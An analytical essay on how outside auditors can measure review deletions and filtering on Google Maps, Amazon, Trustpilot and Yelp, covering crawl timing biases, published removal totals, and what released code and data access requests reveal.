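A missing review looks the same whether Google removed it, its author deleted it or a court complaint forced its removal. Google's *Appeal Maps user-generated content policy enforcement actions* explains that Google can remove content because of other activity on the author's account, so Google may have removed a review without objecting to the review itself.

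The timing of deletions can help distinguish the platform's removals from reviewers' own. In the Google Maps study, the daily risk of deletion for positive reviews peaked at 1.03% on the seventh day after posting, whatever the weekday, then fell to about a tenth of that. Reviewers have no obvious reason to delete their reviews on exactly the seventh day. Even if they made every deletion after the peak, their rate would be about 0.1% a day. In their first week, 1.8% of five-star reviews disappeared, and reviewers deleting at that steady rate would account for at most 0.7 percentage points of the loss. The limit would be higher if reviewers mostly delete reviews soon after posting them.

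A second clue is whether the author's other reviews disappeared too. Among the deleted reviews whose author the team could trace, one in five came from an account whose reviews, at unrelated businesses, all disappeared on the same day. Google had probably removed those accounts, although people who close their own accounts would leave the same pattern.

Google now shows a notice on German profiles with the number of reviews it removed over the past year after defamation complaints. PPC Land's *google maps now shows removed review counts in germany* describes these removals as legally separate from ordinary enforcement. One German bus tour operator in the study lost 46 one-star reviews in four days, some of them posted as long ago as 2018. An auditor who saved the notice before and after the deletions could check whether its count had risen by a similar number.

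Reviews sometimes disappear from a page even though nobody has removed them. In February 2026, reviews vanished from Google's business profiles but stayed in the displayed totals and on the reviewers' own profiles, and most were back by mid-March. A daily crawl would have recorded thousands of deletions that never happened. Comparing the number of reviews collected with the displayed total would have revealed the fault.

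That check fails when the total drops too, as it did in February 2025. Axel describes that episode as a purge of suspected fakes. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Local Reviews Decreasing Over Past 24 Hours* reports that Google promised to "restore accurate review counts", which sounds more like a display fault. Both may have happened at once. The safest course is to keep crawling for several weeks after the main study and report separately any reviews that return. Some of these will be deletions that Google reversed, since its support staff can restore a review. Axel mentions an agency that asked for one review back and also got twelve one-star spam reviews that Google had removed.

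### Reviews that name a member of staff

On 17 April 2026, Google changed its policy to bar businesses from telling staff to ask customers for reviews that identify the employee. Four months later, the Google Maps study found that reviews naming a person disappeared at 1.01 times the rate of other reviews of the same business.

The evidence is too weak to support Axel's conclusion that Google does not enforce the rule. The rule concerns how the business asked for the review, which a crawler cannot see. A customer who thanks a plumber by name without being asked has done nothing wrong. If staff had asked for 8% of the reviews that name someone, and Google deleted those at twice the usual rate, the overall deletion rate for reviews that name someone would be only 1.08 times the usual rate.

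A study of this size could easily miss that. If 900 of about 3,000 deletions were reviews with names, a ratio of 1.01 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.93 to 1.09, before allowing for clustering. Google may also block such reviews before publication, which would keep them out of the data. The result does rule out a filter that deletes a large share of published reviews because they contain a name.

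Without crawls from before April, nobody can tell whether the rule had an effect. An auditor who had started crawling in March could have compared how often reviews with names disappeared before and after the rule. If they had disappeared at 0.8 times the usual rate before it and 1.01 times after it, the rule might well have had an effect.

### How a late first crawl lowers the deletion rate

A filter looks more lenient than it is when the auditor first sees reviews late, because the auditor misses the ones that disappeared fastest. Suppose customers post 1,000 reviews at the same moment. The platform deletes eight on the first day and four on each of the next six days, so the true seven-day deletion rate is 3.2%. No author deletes a review, and each crawl finds every review still online.

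| First crawl | Reviews found | Deletions seen by day 7 | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| After one day | 992 | 24 | 2.4% |
| After four days | 980 | 12 | 1.2% |

The Google Maps study has a mild form of this problem. Its new reviews date from 7 August, but the first crawl was on 11 August, when the oldest were about four days old. If reviews arrived evenly and the risk of deletion was the same every day, the team observed the average new review for 6.1 of its first seven days. A simple share of 1.95% would then correspond to a true rate of about 2.2%.

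The bias is probably smaller than that for five-star reviews, since more than half of their first-week losses came on the seventh day, and larger for negative reviews, which had an early peak of 1.39% on the second day. Correcting the bias would therefore widen the gap between one-star and five-star reviews.

To make the correction, an auditor calculates a separate deletion rate for each day of a review's life, using only the reviews under observation on that day. A review first seen at four days old counts from the fifth day onwards. The auditor then multiplies the daily chances of survival to get the chance that a review lasts a week. In the example, if another 1,000 reviews arrived later and the auditor crawled them from the start, they would provide the missing rates for the first four days.

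No correction can recover reviews that appear and disappear between two daily crawls. Crawling a few hundred busy profiles every hour for a week would show roughly how many reviews the daily crawls miss.

Axel writes that the Spanish gyms in the study received 297 one-star reviews on 1 and 2 August and that 295 were gone by 16 August. But the crawls only began on 11 August, so unless the team had another source, the 297 are only the reviews that were still up that day, and the original attack may have been much larger.

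### Following products known to have bought reviews

A crawl of randomly chosen businesses shows how many reviews disappear, but not whether they should have been removed. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, came closer to answering this by finding products whose sellers were soliciting fake reviews. Research assistants joined Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offered shoppers a refund for buying a product and giving it five stars. Between October 2019 and June 2020, they identified about 1,500 such products and the approximate dates when the sellers were recruiting reviewers.

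The team then collected these products' reviews from Amazon every day, and the full set of reviews twice a month. By the end of the study, Amazon had deleted an average of 43% of each product's reviews. The deleted reviews had stayed up for an average of over 100 days, with a median of 53 days. Monthly crawls would have caught most of these deletions, but a seven-day study like the one on Google Maps would have missed more than half.

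The two deletion rates, 43% and 1.95%, are weak evidence of which company is stricter, because the first covers products whose sellers were buying reviews, over several months, and the second covers ordinary businesses over one week. The rate also depends on when a study runs. Amazon carried out a large purge in mid-March 2020, and a short study that included it would have found a very different rate from one in February.

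A better comparison is with competing Amazon products whose sellers the team had not seen buying reviews, where the deleted share was 23%. The team collected that data later, from August 2020 to January 2021, so some of the difference could reflect a change in Amazon's policy. Even so, the gap suggests that Amazon was deleting fake reviews more often than honest ones. Without the independent evidence from the Facebook posts, a high deletion rate could just as easily mean that Amazon was treating honest sellers harshly.

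He et al. knew which products had bought reviews, but not which individual reviews were fake. Any estimate of the share of fakes Amazon caught therefore depends heavily on how many reviews were bought, which nobody measured. Suppose a product has 100 reviews, 50 of them bought, and Amazon deletes 43. If Amazon deletes 23% of the honest reviews, the same share it deleted of all reviews of competing products, it has removed about 12 honest reviews and 31 bought ones, and has caught 63% of the fakes. If only 30 reviews were bought, it has caught 90%.

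The deleted reviews also had features that readers might take as signs of honesty. They were longer and had more photos, and 98% came from verified purchases. Sellers had asked for these features. He and colleagues read this as a sign that Amazon's detection was fairly sophisticated. That is plausible, but a long review with photos from an honest customer would look the same.

### Checking the totals that platforms publish

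According to *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026), Google blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews in 2025 and published more than a billion. It therefore rejected roughly 22% of all attempts. Google reports blocked and removed reviews as one total, but an outsider can only check the removed ones.

Reviews deleted after publication are probably a small part of the total. If Google deleted 1.95% of a billion published reviews in their first week, that would be about 20 million, or 7% of the total. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from only two regions and deletions of older reviews would add to the count. It is consistent with Google's statement about its 2024 total of 240 million, "the vast majority of which were removed before they were seen", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google credits Gemini for better detection of fake business reviews*.

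Trustpilot, a company-review site, removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) adds that these were 11% of the 70 million submitted and that automated systems caught more than 90% of them. In its results statement, Trustpilot credits its AI models with all 7.8 million removals, so one of the two accounts is imprecise about how the remaining fake reviews were caught.

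Submissions grew much more slowly than removals. Trustpilot received 61 million reviews in 2024, and the share it removed as fake rose from about 7% to 11%. Removals may have risen because more people posted fakes, because the software got better at finding them, or because it started removing more honest reviews.

| Published figure | What a crawl could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
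| Google's 292 million blocked or removed | Deletions of reviews that had appeared | Reviews blocked before publication |
| Google's count of defamation removals on a German profile | Whether about that many reviews vanished | Whether the complaints were justified |
| Trustpilot's 7.8 million fakes removed | Deletions of reviews that had appeared | Whether the reviews were fake |
| Trustpilot's 90% caught automatically | Nothing | Whether software or staff made each decision |

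A crawl could still show that a published total is too low. If a random sample of the companies on Trustpilot implied that 12 million reviews had disappeared in a year, Trustpilot would have to explain why its published total was only 7.8 million. Author deletions and removals for other reasons might account for some of the difference. A result below 7.8 million would neither confirm nor contradict the published total, because Trustpilot could have blocked the rest before anyone saw them.

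To learn about blocked reviews, an auditor needs help from the people who wrote them. Google shows authors the status of their reviews on their Maps profile page. The auditor could recruit 1,000 people who regularly review places, check receipts for their next few visits, and ask them to share each review's status. If Google blocked or deleted 30 of 1,000 reviews of confirmed visits, its error rate for this group would be about 3%, as long as the reviews broke no other rule. The auditor should recruit people before they post, because those who have just lost a review are more likely to volunteer.

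## What outside observation cannot establish

Yelp lets visitors read the reviews its filter hides, so its auditors miss far less than Google's do. But a business owner could not learn even from a complete record of class changes whether the filter is right about a review, or why it changed its decision. For any such claim, an auditor should ask whether the crawls would have recorded anything different if it were false. If not, the crawls are no evidence either way.

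### Whether the filter is accurate

Suppose a site has 1,000 reviews, 100 of them fake, and its filter always hides 100. The table shows three ways the filter could behave between two crawls. A mistake is an honest review the filter hides or a fake one it recommends.

| What the filter does | Mistakes at first | Mistakes later | Changes the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides 100 reviews at random and never reconsiders | about 180 | about 180 | 0 |
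| Starts with 40 mistakes and corrects them all | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Starts with no mistakes and makes 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The auditor sees only the last column. The random filter looks the steadiest, although about 90 of its 100 hidden reviews are honest. The other two look identical, with 20 reviews moving in each direction. A change of class shows only that the filter classified the same review differently at different times.

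There-and-back changes reveal a little more. If the classes stand for honest and fake, and a review's honesty never changes, one of the two moves must have put the review in the wrong class. The same is true of any two consecutive moves, which puts limits on how many of the changes in CHI were wrong:

| Changes per review | Reviews | Fewest wrong moves | Most wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,526 | 0 | 10,526 |
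| 2 | 1,079 | 1,079 | 1,079 |
| 3 to 5 | 166 | 197 | 334 |
| Total | 11,771 | 1,276 | 11,939 |

Between 10% and 90% of the 13,215 changes CHI recorded were wrong. This range supports Amos and colleagues' conclusion that reclassification does not always bring a review closer to the truth, but it doesn't show whether Yelp usually corrects mistakes or makes them.

Yelp's decision about a review can be wrong but still reasonable given what Yelp knew at the time. If a new account posts five reviews in an hour, Yelp may have good reason to hide them, even if the author is honest and was just catching up after a holiday. To judge that decision, an auditor would need the information Yelp had. The assumption that hidden reviews are dishonest is also doubtful, because Yelp hides reviews for other reasons too.

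Amos and colleagues advise platforms not to change a review's class until they are confident that the review is not problematic. A platform could follow this advice by waiting three months before restoring any hidden review. Fewer reviews would probably change class and then change back, and an auditor who treated the rate of change as a measure of quality would record an improvement, even though honest newcomers' reviews would stay hidden for longer.

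### Why a review changed class

Suppose the filter gives every review a score from 0 to 100 and recommends those that score at least 60. Yelp does not disclose whether its software works this way, but the example shows why causes are hard to separate. A review that scores 62 could end up on the Not Recommended page for any of these reasons:

- Yelp raises the threshold to 65.
- Yelp installs a new model, which gives the review 57.
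- Yelp learns something about the author that lowers the score to 57.
- A fault puts the review on the wrong page, although its score is still 62.

In all four cases, the crawls record a Recommended review that became Not Recommended. An auditor who looks at thousands of changes together can sometimes infer the likely cause, because each cause tends to leave a different pattern. But each pattern has at least one other possible explanation.

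| Cause | Expected pattern | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed threshold | Many changes in one interval, all in the same direction | A new signal that only counts against reviews |
| New model | Many changes in one interval, in both directions | A large batch of new account data |
| New data about authors | Changes spread over time, with an author's reviews often moving together | Frequent small updates to a model that relies on author data |
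| Display fault | Many changes that soon reverse | A bad update that engineers withdraw |

A single change of threshold is unlikely to be the main cause of the changes in the CHI data, because Yelp moved similar numbers of reviews up and down, and no crawl had significantly more changes than the others. Several threshold changes in alternating directions could still produce those totals. Counting upward and downward moves separately for each interval would test this. If most moves went up in one interval and down in the next, repeated threshold changes would become a better explanation.

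New data about authors fits the overall pattern best, but a model that Yelp adjusts slightly every week would fit it too. The double listings in CHI-3 fit the last row of the table, whether they came from a fault in the pages or a withdrawn update.

Some changes may have no particular cause. Amos and colleagues suggest that the few reviews that changed class at almost every crawl were especially hard to classify. If their scores were close to the threshold, tiny differences would have been enough to move them back and forth.

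Language models could also cause such differences. Bekavac and Mayer warn that an auditor who reruns X's language model on the same post may get a different label. X stores the first label it receives, so its own decisions do not vary this way. Yelp has added several AI-powered detectors since 2023, but it does not say whether they would give the same review the same score every day.

Crawling more often would show more precisely when a change happened, but not why. Planting reviews could isolate some causes, but it would mislead real customers.

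### What a crawl of two classes would have missed in 2025

Yelp recommended 70% of the reviews from 2025, compared with 78% of the previous year's, according to Yelp (2025). Most of the difference came from a rise in the share of reviews that Yelp removed, rather than from a stricter filter. The table also includes Yelp's reported split for 2023. Yelp rounds its percentages, so they do not always add up to 100.

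| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews contributed | 22 million | 21 million | 22 million |
| Recommended | 78% | 78% | 70% |
| Not Recommended | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Removed by Yelp | 4% | 3% | 11% |
| Removed by the reviewer | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Recommended, as a share of the two main classes | 83.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% |

The last row is calculated from the others. An auditor who collected only Recommended and Not Recommended reviews would have found almost the same split in 2024 and 2025. Given the rounding, the shares for the two years could be equal. Yet Yelp's removals rose from about 0.6 million reviews to 2.4 million. An auditor who tracked missing reviews might have noticed some of this increase, but only for reviews crawled before Yelp removed them.

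If Yelp had become much stricter and hidden more ordinary reviews, the last row should have fallen sharply. It barely moved, which is consistent with scammers posting many extra reviews that Yelp then removed. Those reviews would have lowered the Recommended percentage by increasing the total, even if Yelp treated everyone else's reviews as before.

Yelp's account closures support this explanation. Of the 1.3 million accounts that Yelp closed in 2025, 889,800 were fake airline phone-support accounts. The number of removed reviews rose by about 1.8 million, so two reviews from each of these accounts would explain the whole increase. Yelp's counts for other kinds of removal are much smaller, at about 194,000 reviews that users had reported, 80,000 removed after businesses attracted sudden publicity and 46,000 with inappropriate content. These figures cover only the United States, and some reviews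 may appear in more than one of them.

But Yelp does not say how many reviews the phone-support accounts had posted, and its earlier figures suggest fewer than two each. In 2024 it closed 551,200 accounts, which removed more than 415,300 reviews, or about 0.75 per account. At that rate, the 2025 closures would explain only about one million of the 2.4 million removals. Closures also nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the share of reviews removed fell from 4% to 3%. The scam wave is still the most likely main cause, but Yelp may also have started removing reviews it would previously have left up.

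Frequent crawls could help distinguish between the two explanations. If scammers caused the increase, most of the vanished reviews should be recent posts from new accounts, many of them with phone numbers in the text. If Yelp had become more likely to remove ordinary reviews, the auditor should also see more reviews by established reviewers disappear.

An audit that collected Removed reviews could still miss the wave of scam reviews listing fake airline support numbers if it followed the wrong businesses. These reviews probably appear on pages that travellers visit, so a sample of restaurants might contain hardly any. It is also unclear whether Yelp's Removed section lists reviews that disappear when Yelp closes an account. An auditor can check by saving some reviews from suspicious accounts and looking for them there after the accounts close.

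The CHI data has a similar gap. Amos and colleagues cite Yelp's statement that it filters about a quarter of its reviews, but only 11% of the reviews in CHI were Not Recommended. Some of the difference may come from Removed reviews, which the researchers left out of their analysis, and some from the choice of businesses.

Like Google, Yelp also blocks some reviews before publication, and no crawl can detect them. In 2024, Yelp blocked more than 24,500 reviews after language models flagged possible threats, hate speech or lewd language.

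### Whether the findings still hold

Amos and colleagues studied only Yelp, in one country, during a pandemic. They ask whether a company such as Amazon, which earns money more directly from the sales of the businesses on its site, would filter reviews differently, but they cannot determine this from their Yelp data.

The pandemic also changed what people wrote. In UDIS, the national dataset, 2,845 reviews posted since March 2020 mention masks, or roughly 0.4% of all its unique reviews. That is close to the 0.5% to 0.6% of reviews that changed class during the study. If Yelp had unusual trouble classifying reviews about mask disputes, those reviews could have noticeably raised the rate of reclassification. Amos and colleagues found that reviews mentioning masks gave lower ratings, but did not test whether Yelp reclassified them more often.

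Yelp has also revised the filter since then. In 2024 it improved the software's detection of reviews that were solicited, lacked detail or seemed AI-generated, and in 2025 it worked on detecting conflicts of interest and, again, lack of detail. It filtered nearly 500,000 suspected AI-written reviews in 2025, about 2% of the year's total, but does not say how many it hid and how many it removed. The Princeton-led crawls ended in 2021, before AI chatbots came into wide use, so they contain little or no evidence about how Yelp treats such text.

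These revisions could have changed the rate in either direction. A review's text stays the same unless its author edits it, while information about the author keeps accumulating. If the filter now relies more on text, reviews may change class less often. But each improvement to the AI detector could reclassify many old reviews at once.

A new crawl of the CHI businesses could test whether text has become more important to the filter. In 79% of the CHI cases where Yelp reclassified a review by an author with several reviews, all of that author's reviews were in the same class afterwards. That share should be lower if Yelp now gives more weight to the text and less to the author. If it is unchanged, the revisions probably did not alter how much the filter relies on authors.

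The recrawl would not show why the overall rate had changed, because the pandemic ended, AI writing spread and Yelp revised its software between the two sets of crawls.

### What published code can add

Examining a platform's code could settle some questions about cause that crawling its pages cannot. Bekavac and Mayer examined the code for X's main feed, as updated in September 2025. They started from the posts a user sees and traced each decision back to the data behind it. Among other things, they asked whether paying for X's blue checkmark gives an author's posts more reach.

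The code X published in 2023 multiplied the score of a paying author's post by four for viewers who followed the author and by two for those who didn't. In the 2025 release, these multipliers are gone or belong to code that no longer runs. The checkmark is now one of the inputs to a model that X has not released, so an outsider can't tell whether it raises a post's score, lowers it or makes no difference.

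The published code also omits the real weights used to rank posts, which X sets elsewhere. The feed combines predictions about what a user will do, such as liking a post or replying to it, and gives each prediction a weight. All 30 weights are zero in the published code, so with those values the predictions would not affect the ranking.

Old code can also mislead an auditor. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in files left over from 2023. They would have reported these as gaps in X's disclosure if they had not checked whether the current feed still uses those files.

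A similar release from Yelp could show whether the filter counts a reviewer's friends directly, which an auditor cannot determine from statistical models of its decisions. If Yelp included the dates and values of its settings, the auditor could also check whether the threshold changed in the same week as a wave of reclassifications.

X's published code would be little help with dates. In 2023, X's owner said the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public repository has had only two substantial updates since its launch. X published a separate, rewritten version in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. They also point out that outsiders can't confirm which published code runs on the live site, how often a rule takes effect or what difference it makes to users.

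Even the complete, current code for Yelp's filter would not show whether its decisions are accurate. An auditor could run the code on a review and get the same decision as Yelp, but would still not know whether the reviewer had eaten at the restaurant.

### What personal data requests can add

European and UK data protection law lets people ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used such requests to study how Uber divides fares with its drivers. The non-profit Worker Info Exchange made the requests on behalf of 258 UK drivers, whose files covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

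Until 2023, Uber took a fixed 25% of each fare. It then introduced dynamic pricing, which lets the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately. Drivers could no longer see what passengers paid, so nobody could have learned Uber's cut by watching the app, but the files that Uber sent in response to the requests included the fares. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's average cut was still 25%, as the company had said, while its median cut had risen to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and its share tended to be larger when the fare was higher.

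The files contained no trip identifier, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. For a year from February 2022, the field that had held the passenger's fare seemed to contain something else, so the researchers could not calculate Uber's cut for that period. A Yelp auditor could face the same problem if a field called "reliability score" changed its meaning between two requests.

The drivers volunteered from a UK workforce of about 100,000, and those with complaints may have been more likely to take part. Binns and colleagues also could not isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards, but passenger demand and the number of drivers may have changed too.

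Yelp reviewers in the UK or the EU could make similar requests. Suppose Yelp hid a reviewer's post on 10 March and its files include a dated reliability score for the account. If the score fell that day, Yelp probably hid the post because of new information about the author. If the score stayed the same, a change to the model or threshold becomes more plausible. But Yelp may not keep such a score, or may refuse to release it. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers to get answers from companies.

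The auditor would also have to rely on reviewers who agree to share their files, and people who post fake reviews have good reason to refuse. The files could therefore help explain why Yelp hid honest people's reviews, but would reveal almost nothing about the fake reviews it recommended.
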